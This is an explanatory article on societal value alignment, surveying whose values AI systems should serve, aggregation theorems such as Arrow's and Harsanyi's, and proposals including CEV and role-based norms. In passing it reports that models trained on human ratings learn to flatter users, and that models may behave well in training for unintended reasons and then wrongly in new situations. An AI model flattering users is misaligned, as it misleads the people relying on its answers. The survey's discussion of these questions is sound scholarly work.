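# Societal value alignment: whose values AI should follow and how norms can be computed from them

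## Individual alignment and societal alignment

Societal value alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence (AI) systems serve everyone they affect, including people who never use them and people who disagree about what is good. It is one part of AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to pursue the goals we want. The "we" is ambiguous, because a platform's operator, its users and the users' neighbours may want different things from the same software.

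Researchers haven't agreed on a definition of value alignment. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions varied, were often shallow and were missing from some papers. Their definition includes balancing the conflicting ethical and political demands of different groups. Many earlier definitions leave open whether disagreement between people is part of the problem. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, collected several that refer to "our" values, or to what "humans" would judge to be bad, without specifying whether this covers all of humanity, some representative group or only the person running the system.

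### Whose goals the system pursues

Korinek and Balwit, using tools from economics, distinguish two kinds of alignment. An AI system has *direct alignment* if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of how it affects anyone else. It has *social alignment*, or societal alignment, if it pursues goals consistent with those of society more broadly, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. Who counts as affected is a further question. They use "operator" to mean the party that creates, runs and controls the system, but acknowledge that this is a simplification because different parties can fill those roles.

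Direct alignment requires the operator to work out what she wants and convey it to the system, which must then turn it into the right actions. Any of these three steps can fail. In one example, a man who wants to call his brother Jonathan at eleven at night tells his phone to "call Jon" and wakes his boss instead. He knows what he wants but fails to convey it.

Their example of a failed implementation is a hiring tool. A developer named Ted builds an algorithm to screen résumés and leaves race out of the training data because he wants the algorithm to be free of racial bias. The algorithm picks up correlates of race, such as names, addresses and educational institutions, and reproduces the bias in the data. Direct alignment fails because the algorithm doesn't do what Ted wanted.

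The contrasting case is a social network. Mark builds a recommendation model that succeeds in maximising user engagement, roughly the time and attention that people give the platform. Political polarisation rises sharply, and Mark changes nothing when he finds out. This is a failure of social alignment because the system does what its operator wants but harms everybody else. Korinek and Balwit assume the polarisation for their example; field experiments would have to measure how much real feeds polarise people.

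They also give a second version of the feed case, in which Mark is dismayed by the polarisation. The software and its effects are identical, but now this is a failure of direct alignment, because Mark gave the system a narrower goal than the one he held. So we can't tell from a system's behaviour alone which kind of failure has occurred. The same is true of Ted's tool. Rejected applicants are harmed whether or not Ted wanted the bias, but if he had wanted it, the tool would have been directly aligned and socially misaligned.

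The remedy depends on this difference. Ted and the dismayed Mark have every reason to fix their systems once they learn of the fault, and better engineering will help them. The indifferent Mark has no such reason, and better engineering might make things worse by increasing polarisation along with the engagement he wants. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the point to institutions in general, arguing that a system perfectly aligned with the organisation that runs it can still lead to bad outcomes if that organisation's goals conflict with those of other institutions and individuals.

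### Externalities and the ideal benchmark

In economists' terms, direct and social alignment differ because of *externalities*, which are effects on people who neither agreed to them nor were compensated for them. A system imposes externalities when it surveils people, manipulates consumers into buying things on false pretexts, or discriminates unfairly among loan applicants. Pecuniary externalities work through prices. If AI displaces workers without generating enough new jobs, demand for labour falls and so do wages, including those of people who have never used the system. Externalities can also be positive. A tool that aids scientific discovery may benefit society far more than it benefits its developer.

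Korinek and Balwit want a system's costs and benefits to other people to be weighed as society would weigh them, which doesn't require driving externalities to zero. A system that creates a lot of value may well be worth having even if it displaces some jobs, while many forms of mass surveillance may not be. On their view, some losses don't count against a system at all. If one company's AI takes market share from a rival, the system can still be socially aligned at the level of the country, because our norms permit competition that is lawful and benefits consumers.

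They define full success with a benchmark, *ideal social alignment*, which rests on two assumptions. The first is that society has a complete set of preferences over every choice the system might face, where a *preference* is a ranking of one outcome above another. The second is that society itself creates, operates and fully controls the system. Under these assumptions, the social problem becomes the same as the direct one, because society is the operator. A perfectly altruistic operator could achieve the same result, but if she misreads what society wants, or society changes its mind, she is in effect a dictator, even if she means well.

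Korinek and Balwit regard the benchmark as unattainable in practice. The second assumption doesn't hold, since private companies build and run many of these systems. The first is the deeper problem, because people disagree and there is no general way to combine their rankings into one coherent ranking. Condorcet observed in 1785 that majority preferences can be circular, with one majority preferring A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, under some modest-looking conditions, the only way to combine rankings without difficulties of this sort is to let one person decide everything.

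Their fallback is a *partial ordering*, meaning the rankings on which society broadly agrees. Everyone may rank A above both B and C but disagree about whether B is better than C. A system then counts as socially aligned if its choices fit the agreed rankings and as misaligned if they contradict them. This is much like a declaration of human rights, which fixes certain entitlements and leaves people free to differ about the rest. More pairs of options can be ranked if near-universal agreement is enough, but fewer can be ranked as the group grows from a club to a country to the whole world.

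This standard is workable but fairly weak. The partial ordering doesn't rank options that people disagree about, so a system could be aligned in this sense and still outrage half the population. The test also becomes easier to pass as a society agrees on less. Korinek and Balwit recognize this gap and leave it to governance, whose role, they say, is to resolve such conflicts and establish norms that record the result.

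### Worth adopting, and acceptable to everyone else

In *Norms for Beneficial A.I*, Fernandes, Santos and Lopes (2020) argue that people will adopt an AI system only if it gives them an advantage, and that without buyers there will be no production and less research. An AI that maximised the welfare of the whole world would often have to act against its owner, so few people would choose it. But if the owner's advantage makes other people worse off, those people may push for heavy regulation of AI or even its abolition. The authors call reconciling the interests of these two groups the *societal value alignment problem*. A system must be advantageous for its adopters (*individual rationality*) and also better for non-adopters, and so for everyone in the society (*societal rationality*).

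Adoption is an individual's decision to delegate choices to an AI, while acceptance is society's opinion of such systems, which will influence the law. Before exploring the problem in a simulated society, Fernandes and colleagues also assume that an AI can accurately estimate the goals of everyone it deals with, though they concede that nobody has solved this yet. The assumption is useful because any conflict that remains can't result from the AI misunderstanding someone.

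Their test is stricter than Korinek and Balwit's in one respect. A system that creates great value but puts some people out of work can be socially aligned if society would accept the trade, but it fails societal rationality unless the people who lost their jobs also end up better off. Fernandes and colleagues also see a weakness in any test that requires only that non-adopters be no worse off than before. If adopters grow richer, non-adopters can fall behind them without losing anything in absolute terms.

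### Preferences, values and norms

Preferences are convenient because people reveal them whenever they make a choice, but they are a poor guide to what people care about. Edelman and colleagues give the example of someone who puts career ahead of relationships. The ranking looks the same whether it comes from ambition or social pressure. Similarly, an hour of compulsive scrolling looks the same in a record of choices as an hour well spent.

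A *value* is a standard by which people judge outcomes and conduct, such as equality or honesty. Values can provide the reasons for a preference, which a ranking alone leaves out. A person's or group's *value system* is its values together with the weight of each. Two nurses may both value honesty and kindness but disagree about whether to tell a frightened patient the odds because they weigh the two values differently. A *norm* is a rule that permits, forbids or requires behaviour in a group. For example, the norm "don't read a colleague's messages" protects the value of privacy. Some norms are informal, and communities enforce them through disapproval or by taking their business elsewhere. Others are laws, which the state enforces with penalties.

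People who complain that society can't agree on what AI should do often confuse conflicting values with conflicting interests. Suppose two families bid for the same flat, each through an AI agent. They agree that offers should be honest and that the seller should take the best one. Although their values match, their interests conflict because only one family can have the flat, so even a scrupulously honest agent for one family works against the other.

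Now suppose two people disagree over whether an online forum should carry a demeaning but lawful post, though neither stands to gain or lose from the decision. Neither uses the forum or belongs to the group the post insults. One holds that free speech matters because it helps people find the truth and govern themselves. The other puts dignity and safety first.

Different remedies suit the two cases. Compensation can often ease a conflict of interests. Korinek and Balwit suggest that a government could tax an activity that harms others and give the revenue to the people harmed. Paying one of the two people arguing about the forum would not settle their argument. They would have to exchange reasons, and Edelman and colleagues object that preference-based methods leave no room for this. Such methods can record that one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another group the reverse,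 which makes a moral disagreement look like a difference in taste. Actual disputes tend to involve both interests and values. Members of the insulted group, for example, have both at stake.

### Scoring outcomes for a whole society

A *social welfare function* is a formula that scores an outcome for a whole society based on how well each member fares. Society then chooses the outcome with the highest score. A utilitarian function adds up everyone's welfare with equal weight. A Rawlsian function, named after the philosopher John Rawls, uses the welfare of the worst-off person as the score. The example below uses invented numbers to apply both functions to a feed like Mark's.

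| Outcome | Owner | User | Non-user | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed that maximises engagement | 12 | 5 | 1 | 18 | 1 |
| Feed that limits divisive posts | 7 | 6 | 4 | 17 | 4 |
| No feed | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 |

The engagement-maximising feed ranks first by the sum (12 + 5 + 1 = 18), although two of the three people prefer the limited feed. The limited feed ranks first by the minimum, because its worst-off person has 4, compared with 3 under no feed and 1 under the engagement-maximising feed. All three people prefer the limited feed to no feed. They don't agree unanimously on any other pair, so a strict partial ordering would contain only that ranking.

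The sum also depends on giving a point of the owner's welfare the same weight as a point of anyone else's. Halving the owner's scores changes the sums to 12, 13.5 and 7.5, which puts the limited feed first.

Korinek and Balwit understand why welfare functions would appeal to AI developers, since maximising a score is already central to how they train systems. But they warn of two limits. First, commonly used welfare functions count only consequences, while society may also care about duties. Many people would object to a feed that lied to its users, for example, even if the lie raised every number in the table. Second, a welfare function requires complete social preferences, the same assumption that made ideal social alignment unattainable.

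### How developers shape a language model

Chatbots run on large language models, programs that first learn to predict text from a large body of writing. Much of their assistant-like behavior comes from further training, and one widely used method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare several answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second program, the *reward model*, learns from these comparisons to predict which answers raters will like, and scores new answers accordingly. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often. Edelman and colleagues class RLHF as a preference-based method, and it shares the weakness of preferences, since a comparison records what a rater chose but not why. The comparisons also record only the raters' choices, so people who are affected by an answer but took no part in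 the rating count only to the extent that the raters considered them.

A *model specification* is a developer's written account of how its model should behave. Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Such a document has little effect unless it is used in training, so Anthropic has its model, Claude, write conversations where the constitution might be relevant, write responses in line with it, and rank possible responses, much as human raters would. All of this material can be used to train later versions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command for deciding which instruction prevails when those of OpenAI, a developer and a user conflict. Developers and users can override most of the specification's rules, which are defaults, but not a small set of hard rules. Neither company claims that its models fully follow the text. OpenAI's reasons include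 that training lags behind revisions, that it can't cover every situation, and that a model may produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave wrongly in new situations.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* both fall between direct and societal alignment. The *Model Spec* aims to prevent serious harm "to users or others", which includes people outside the conversation. But OpenAI treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal and doesn't want its models to pursue it autonomously. It reasons that if it trained models to obey or disobey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for a very large number of people. *Claude's Constitution* distinguishes principals, whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from third parties, whose interests it should give weight to. Where these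 conflict, Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what the client asks for but follows the safety codes. An agent like this, bidding for a flat on behalf of one family, would be honest and considerate towards a rival family but would still try to get the flat.

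## Whose values count

A developer who wants a model to respect third parties, as Anthropic does, still has to decide who they are. When an agent bids for a flat, the family bidding against it clearly counts. The neighbours may count too, and perhaps the people who will live in the building in fifty years. Some researchers would leave the question to the public by building AI that follows society's combined ethical views. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this approach *social choice ethics*. He argues that designers would still have to decide who counts, because a society has no single combined view until somebody chooses how to form one.

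### Three choices that come before any vote

Baum divides the job into three choices: whose values to include (*standing*); how to find out what those values are, for example by asking people or watching what they do (*measurement*); and how to combine the answers into one view that the AI can act on (*aggregation*).

His running example is a self-driving car that can travel faster, which suits its occupants, or slower, which saves energy and suits almost everyone else. In a hypothetical village, 100 people own such cars and 150 don't. When riding, 80 of the owners choose the fast setting and 20 choose the slow one, but on a questionnaire 70 of the 100 say that cars should go slowly. Of the non-owners, 120 want slow cars and 30 want fast ones.

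| Standing | Measurement | Aggregation | Default speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | Settings they pick | Majority | Fast, 80 to 20 |
| Owners | Questionnaire | Majority | Slow, 70 to 30 |
| Everyone | Owners' settings, non-owners' answers | Majority | Slow, 140 to 110 |
| Everyone | Owners' settings, non-owners' answers | Fast unless both groups favour slow | Fast |

Each villager holds the same views in every row. People often disagree with their own behaviour, so the owners who ride fast but vote for slow speeds need not be hypocrites. Baum points out that it is easy to record their driving or give them a questionnaire, and that someone could claim either method captures their "true" view.

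Real measurements differ just as much. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future compared with the present, in which discount rates ranged from −6% to infinity. A negative rate means that people value a future gain more than the same gain today, and an infinite rate means that they give the future gain no value. Some of the variation arises because the studies asked about different goods, such as money and health, but Baum attributes much of it to the studies' methods.

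Aggregation can go wrong even when nobody has consciously chosen a rule. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it on Twitter, so people who wrote to it constantly had more influence than people who wrote once, and a vocal minority soon taught it to be obscene. Another problem is that some people hold values they refuse to trade off against anything else. If one person thinks heavy pollution is forbidden whatever the benefit, and another thinks the same about restricting how people drive, then adding up strength of feeling puts infinite weight on both sides.

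Before the villagers could vote on these choices, somebody would have to decide who may vote and how to count the ballots. In the United States and elsewhere, for example, women first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them. Arrow's theorem does not help at this stage because it is about aggregating rankings, and it takes the voters and their rankings as given.

Baum's argument shows that designers have to start with some choice about whose values count. Programming in a moral theory instead of consulting public opinion doesn't avoid that choice. As Baum says, a utilitarian designer still has to decide whether to count the welfare of future people. But the argument doesn't show that all starting points are equally arbitrary, and the history of voting rights suggests that a bad one can sometimes correct itself.

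### Hard cases for standing

Baum's definition of standing covers people's ethical views. A newborn has interests but no ethical views, so the question of whose opinion the AI's designers should ask for is separate from the question of whose welfare the AI should take into account.

*Non-users* are the easiest case, because they can answer surveys and the harm to them is often plain. Baum cites a study in which self-driving cars' energy use per mile varied by 13% depending on how they were programmed to drive. If a car learns its driving habits only from its occupants, nobody else has a say in that difference. Fernandes and colleagues would object that few people will buy a car that follows strangers' preferences, which is a reason to limit the weight given to non-users' values but not to set it at zero.

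*Foreigners* also can't vote for the government that regulates the system. SCAI's *Values & Norms To Align AI*, a statement from the Singapore Conference on AI, proposes that the whole world agree on a few minimum norms, much as it has with basic human rights. States, or bodies such as the European Union, would set more demanding ones, and companies and individuals would choose the rest. Foreigners would then have a say only in the minimum norms, so the scheme works best for systems whose effects, unlike car emissions, stay within one country.

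About a quarter of the world's population is under 15. Elections exclude *children* on the grounds that they can't yet make reasoned judgements. Baum thinks the exclusion may do little harm as long as parents have standing, since parents invest heavily in their children's success. But parents protect their children's interests better than they represent their children's opinions. For example, young people tend to be more accepting of gay and transgender people, a difference that matters a good deal for a chatbot, though little for a self-driving car. Parents also represent their children poorly when the parents' own conduct is the issue.

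*Future people* can't answer a survey, and living people tend to discount their interests. Baum expects an AI to neglect them unless its designers give them standing from the start. But the Earth should remain habitable for a few billion years, so if every future person had a vote, living people would have almost no say. Somebody would also have to cast those votes by proxy, and choosing the proxy is another decision about standing. Considering future people's interests is less awkward than counting their votes, because a rule against leaving later generations a ruined climate protects them without any estimate of how many there will be.

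The same goes for *animals*. We can watch a cow's behaviour or scan its brain, but inferring its ethics from this requires sweeping assumptions. Its interest in avoiding pain is much easier to establish. Baum worries that robots that manage livestock and learn their values only from people could perpetuate the cruelty of factory farms, or worsen it if managers' indifference replaces farmhands' empathy. Robots that also took the animals into account might find kinder methods that cost little. They might also find that some conflicts are unavoidable and, in the extreme case, conclude that the livestock should go free. Advanced AI systems, if they ever deserved standing, would raise the problem of numbers again, since anyone can copy them.

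That leaves *people with cruel or misinformed views*. *Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026), a workshop paper on what AI should be aligned with, uses corporal punishment as an example. It cites UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, while about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but an AI that learned from what parents do would find far more support for violence than one that learned from what they believe.

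A designer could exclude the cruel, as some democracies disenfranchise people convicted of serious crimes. Baum objects that the designer must then define who is antisocial, and past definitions of madness give little reason for confidence. People could also abuse the power to exclude. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) lists ways to rig the outcome, from giving standing only to allies to asking loaded questions. In its most extreme case, someone kills everybody who holds rival values, and an AI that follows the values of those still alive then adopts the killer's. Some influence on values, such as teaching philosophy, is benign, so designers need a standard for telling good influence from bad. They can't take that standard from society's combined values, because the manipulator has changed them.

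It seems safer to count everybody's values but limit the effect anyone's views can have on other people. *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) treats preferences in roughly this way, as evidence about what an AI should do but not the final standard, because they may rest on misinformation or on adaptation to oppression. Misinformation, at least, can be corrected. A father may smack his son because he wants him to learn and thinks smacking helps. If he came to believe that it doesn't, he might no longer want to do it.

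### What people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) distinguishes what people ask for from their *volition*, which is what they would choose if they knew the facts. For example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A satisfies his request but not his volition. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI work out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together.

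The AI would model what each living person would want after reflection and act where the results agree. Yudkowsky says it should hold back when a person's extrapolated wishes contradict one another, are too hard to predict, or are so far from her present views that she couldn't understand them. He also thinks preventing an outcome should require less agreement than bringing one about. For example, if our far-extrapolated selves would probably love cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp today, that is a good reason not to destroy cheesecakes but a poor reason to fill our lives with them.

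CEV is only a starting procedure, and it could replace itself if people turned out to want something else. Yudkowsky leaves several questions about who counts to its output. For example, the extrapolated majority would decide whether chimpanzees become citizens and what to do about infants, whose own minds contain no plan to grow into adults. He accepts that programmers still choose where the process starts, and writes that the "decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision".

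Yudkowsky's own essay raises the most disturbing objection, which is that if only 20% of people turned out to be kind on reflection, the other 80% might vote to disenfranchise them, or allow anyone with enough computing power to create and torture innocent minds. He calls this a real possibility. Even so, he refuses to write a bill of rights into the starting procedure, because whoever writes it rules everyone else, and he expects that if he listed ten rights he would get at least three wrong. He argues that we shouldn't trust our own principles, since we wouldn't advise terrorists to trust theirs if they were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a mistake.

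His safeguard is a Last Judge, a tolerant person who looks at the predicted outcome and can switch the system off but can't steer it. This is much less power than writing the rules, but it still lets one person veto humanity's moral judgment based on their own, so the question of who deserves the position remains.

Baum doubts that reflection improves people's values. The philosopher David Benatar reasoned his way to the view that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. Few people hold that view before they study philosophy. Yudkowsky could reply that CEV requires agreement, so one philosopher's conclusion wouldn't decide the outcome. But no one knows whether billions of people would converge on anything better, and no one can run the extrapolation to find out. CEV therefore offers little guidance to someone releasing a chatbot this year. Yudkowsky declared the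 essay obsolete within two days of writing it, because he had conflated a good starting procedure with a good place to live.

### Principles that people with different moralities could accept

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that the task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection even though their moral beliefs differ. He doesn't try to predict where everybody's reflection would end up. He explores three ways to find such principles. The first is to look for what different moral traditions already agree on, with human rights as a leading candidate. The second is to use Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, behind which people choose principles without knowing who they will be. Researchers have since tried this in experiments. The third is to use social choice, which again requires Baum's three decisions.

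Existing agreement tends to be missing on the questions where we need it most. Kazeev and Phan cite a 2023 count of 67 countries that criminalise consensual same-sex activity. A chatbot that talks to gay teenagers in those countries can't rely on a worldwide consensus about how to treat them. Gabriel can fairly reply that his standard is what people would endorse on reflection, which present opinion doesn't settle. But his approach then depends on predicting what they would endorse, which is much the same difficulty that CEV has.

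The veil needs no existing consensus, but it also has critics. Neuman reviews several, including the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who argued that ideals of impartiality can let a dominant group pass off its standpoint as universal. Someone told to forget her race may also have to forget what racism does to people. Defenders can answer that Rawls's choosers don't know who they are but still know how societies work, so they can know that racism exists without knowing whether they will suffer from it.

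The veil also has a deeper problem, which is that it doesn't lead to a single principle. It stops people from favouring themselves, but it doesn't determine how much risk of ending up badly off they should accept. Neuman notes that the economist John Harsanyi also imagined people choosing without knowing their place in society. If they have an equal chance of being anyone and want the highest expected welfare, they will favour the largest total welfare. Rawls thought they would protect the worst-off. These two welfare functions gave different results for the social media feed in the last section.

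Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, start from the claims people have on how an AI behaves. They reject two common targets for alignment, the user's intentions and the formula "helpful, honest and harmless". They argue that both give too little guidance when a system affects several parties, and that neither accounts for the need to justify the system's conduct to those parties. They propose instead principles that come out of a fair process. In the case of the flat, such principles might give the rival family a claim to honest dealing but not to the agent's help in winning.

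This explains well why non-users and foreigners matter, since an AI's actions can affect people who never agreed to its terms of service. It works less well for those who can't make a claim for themselves. A trustee for a small child could ask whether we will be able to justify our decision to her when she grows up. But we can never justify a decision to a hen, so we need another reason to protect her, such as the fact that she can suffer.

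### Norms for a role, and the institutions around it

All of these proposals look for principles that would hold across society. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) argues instead that different AI systems should follow different norms, depending on their social role. An AI that marks exams should do what we expect of a good examiner, rather than try to satisfy the student, who wants a high grade, or the average preference of humanity. The people with a stake in a role would negotiate its standards. For an examiner, those people are students, teachers and the employers who rely on the grades.

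Role-based norms make it easier to decide whose values count, because the stakeholders in exam marking are easier to identify than the stakeholders in the future of the universe. They also suit people who disagree about much else, since an atheist and a bishop can want the same things from an examiner. But some existing roles are unjust. Kazeev and Phan object that if the negotiating parties hold bad values, the procedure may endorse those values. Their evidence includes a survey in which about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job through personal connections was common.

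That survey question measures how common people think the practice is, and people who resent it can still report that it is common. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also require agreement among all relevant stakeholders, who would include applicants without connections. Kazeev and Phan's stronger evidence is that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon thought accepting a bribe was never justifiable. If the weaker parties in a negotiation have come to accept a corrupt system as normal, their agreement doesn't make it fair.

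An AI examiner may also perform its role perfectly inside a school that has the wrong goals. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of political pressure that makes schools concentrate on standardised test scores. Voters and parents then argue about how to raise scores, and a shared wish for creative or well-rounded citizens never becomes a policy. They use the term *full-stack alignment* for aligning AI systems and institutions at the same time. Without it, distortions accumulate. For example, a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric for the software, daily active users for the company and quarterly revenue for the market.

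To prevent this, Edelman and colleagues want *thick models of value*, which would record why a person holds a value and how it supports her other values, and would distinguish it from cravings and fads. An assistant with such a model might work out that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. Edelman and colleagues think written principles are not enough, because plain text can leave unclear what a value is and how to apply it in a new situation. They give the example of an AI moderator that bans members of a minority for reclaiming a slur.

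The proposal's weakest point is that somebody has to judge what counts as a real value. Compulsive scrolling is an easy case. A nun's vow of obedience is harder, because one observer will see deep commitment and another will see social pressure. Edelman and colleagues compare thick models to a grammar, which restricts what can count as a sentence but not what people say. They add that preference-based methods implicitly rely on similar judgements, because a researcher can ask about only a few of the infinitely many possible comparisons and needs some idea of what people value to choose them. This is a good answer to defenders of preferences, but it doesn't settle who should judge cases like the nun's vow. The approach is also new, and its proponents describe it as mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

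### Aspirations in place of preferences

Kazeev and Phan argue that even coherent and sincere preferences can ruin a society, and that AI should follow the values people aspire to rather than the ones their behavior reveals. Their best evidence comes from AI. People say they want accurate and honest answers, but they tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so models trained on those ratings learn to flatter them.

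Their remedy is a fixed *floor* of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. The AI's objective is competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, but it can't violate these constraints to get a better result. It may draft a persuasive sales pitch, for instance, but not invent a customer's testimonial. It also may not lie to patients to make them take their medicine, even if the lie works, whereas an AI following CEV might lie if idealised people would approve. If no helpful answer meets the constraints, the AI refuses. Above the floor, it should adapt to its users, both in manners and on real disagreements such as individualism versus collectivism.

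Someone has to decide which aspirations go on the list, and it omits some that many people hold, such as living in a devout society or an equal one. Kazeev and Phan would publish the floor with reasons and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. But they see no need for a new institution, because public benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already govern the floor in practice. In Baum's terms, this gives most of the standing to the people who build and test AI, while everyone else may object but has no vote.

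Kazeev and Phan reply that a majority can be wrong, and that training on preferences isn't democratic either, since it follows whichever raters the developer hired. They also deny that the floor is merely one culture's taste. Each part can be checked against something other than opinion: accuracy against reality, competence against outcomes, honesty against the model's own estimates, and lawfulness against whether rules apply predictably.

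This defence is strong for accuracy but weaker for competence, because Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal determine which outcome to measure. Suppose that a father wants his son to obey by bedtime and asks an AI whether to smack him. Corporal punishment at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions. The AI could report the developmental harms accurately and then help the father anyway, without breaching any of the constraints. Kazeev and Phan say that safety limits on lawful but harmful answers would remain, but they don't derive those limits from the floor. They also give no reason to count the son, who isn't the user. The floor sets standards for how an AI should treat the truth and the law, but largely leaves open who has standing.

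### One car, several verdicts

Suppose one of the village's cars is on an empty motorway where its fast and slow settings are both legal. Its owner usually picks the fast setting but says that cars should go slowly. The car's emissions will affect people abroad and people not yet born. Only Baum discusses this choice, so the verdicts for the other proposals are inferred from what each one requires.

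A manufacturer that follows owners' recorded choices will set the default to fast. Under role-based norms, the default depends on what the car is for. A private car resembles a chauffeur, who drives as his passenger likes within the law. A city shuttle serves the whole town, including people who live along the route, so the same software might drive more slowly in a shuttle than in a private car.

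Kazeev and Phan's minimum standard allows either speed, as long as the car reports its energy use accurately. They list growth versus conservation among the disagreements where an AI should adapt to its users. But their slogan about aspirations favours the slower speed, because the owner endorses it when she stops to think.

Gabriel and Keeling's approach would require a justification that a farmer abroad whose climate is warming could accept. Saving the owner nine minutes is a weak justification, so the approach favours a slow default with an override for emergencies. Behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, people don't know which generation they belong to, so the unborn count as well. Choosers who protect the worst-off would probably go slowly. Choosers who add up expected welfare would decide based on the figures, and might go fast if the electricity is clean.

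Edelman and colleagues could reasonably ask why the owner is in a hurry. If her employer docks her pay for lateness, changing the car's default doesn't address the cause, and the employer's rule needs attention too. CEV may not produce an answer. If humanity's extrapolated wishes are too chaotic to read, Yudkowsky wants a young AI to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, who would then have to choose the speed herself.

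## What theorems say about combining preferences

Once the people of Baum's village have decided whose views count and how to measure them, they still need an *aggregation rule* to combine the answers. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of such rules, and its most famous results are proofs that no rule can have every property we would like. These theorems explain several odd things that can happen when developers train chatbots on people's choices. They don't prove that nobody can align an AI with a whole society, though some writers have concluded that they do.

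### Arrow's theorem and the ways around it

Arrow's theorem, which stood in the way of Korinek and Balwit's ideal benchmark, concerns rules that take a ranking of the options from each person and produce a ranking for society. With three or more options, no such rule meets all of these conditions:

- It works for every combination of rankings that people might hold (*universal domain*).
- It produces a complete ranking without cycles.
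- If everyone prefers X to Y, it ranks X above Y (*unanimity*, also called the Pareto condition).
- Its ranking of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two (*independence of irrelevant alternatives*).
- No single person's preferences always prevail (*no dictator*).

Relaxing any one of the conditions can avoid the impossibility. The first requires the rule to handle every possible pattern of disagreement, but real disagreements are often more limited. Suppose each villager has a favourite speed for the cars and likes other speeds less the further they are from it. Then majority voting produces no cycles, apart from ties, and the median villager's favourite beats every other speed. This works because speeds lie on a line, unlike the possible replies to a question about abortion.

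Arrow's rules also use only the order of each person's options and ignore how much she cares. Later research, which *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) briefly reviews, combines scores, grades and approvals as well. But the economist Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's result still holds for scores if we can't compare one person's scale with another's.

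Instead of ranking the options, a rule could also pick one at random, with probabilities that depend on the votes. Drawing one ballot at random and choosing its top option gives every voter equal power and never picks an option that everyone ranks below another option.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

John Harsanyi, whose choosers behind the veil favoured the largest total welfare, proved a theorem in 1955 that arrives at a sum without any veil. His people rank lotteries as well as sure outcomes. For example, someone might compare a medium-speed car with an even chance of a fast or a slow one. Harsanyi assumed that each person ranks lotteries by *expected utility*, the average of her utilities for the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and that society does the same. He also assumed that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is. It follows that, up to a constant,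 society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

The indifference condition makes society's utility depend only on the individual utilities. Expected utility then makes this dependence linear, because each person and society must value a coin flip between two outcomes at the average of the outcomes' values. If society also sides with anyone whose preference nobody else opposes, the weights on individual utilities are all positive.

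Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. Choices between lotteries show how strongly a person feels about one outcome relative to another, but the unit used to measure her utility is arbitrary. We can multiply Ann's utilities by ten, divide her weight by ten, and get the same social ranking. In the earlier feed example, halving the owner's scores put a different option first, and Harsanyi's conditions do not determine whether to halve them.

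Some people also reject his assumption about society. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that it leaves no room for fair procedures. If two patients are equally ill and there is only one dose of medicine, a society that is indifferent about who gets it must, under this assumption, also be indifferent between giving it to one of them outright and tossing a coin, though many of us would prefer the coin toss.

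### Two arguments that go from theorems to AI

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) sets Arrow's theorem aside. He takes it to rest on two constraints that he suggests may not apply to AI: people's preferences can't be compared, and honest voting has to be made worthwhile. (The second belongs to a related theorem and isn't one of Arrow's conditions.) He relies instead on impossibility theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about comparing populations of different sizes.

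One of these theorems works roughly as follows. There are 1,000 people at a very high welfare of 100. The first change makes them slightly happier and adds a huge number of people at welfare 1, whose lives are barely worth living. This doesn't seem worse, since the original people gain and the new lives are good. The second change puts everyone at 2. If the added group is large enough, someone who dislikes inequality should find this at least as good. The third change raises everyone to 3, which is clearly better. But most of us also think that the original 1,000 people were at least as good as any number of lives at 3, which contradicts the result of the three changes, even though each step looked reasonable.

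Eckersley concludes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives shouldn't have an objective that ranks every pair of outcomes. They should be uncertain, either leaving some pairs unranked or assigning probabilities to the possible rankings. He proves that a system that leaves pairs unranked must suspend judgement on at least two steps of the circle. If the system uses probabilities instead, it must have at least a 1/*n* chance of violating some step in a circle of *n* steps, because every complete ranking violates at least one step and the chances therefore add up to at least 1. In the four-step example, at least one principle has at least a 25% chance of being wrong.

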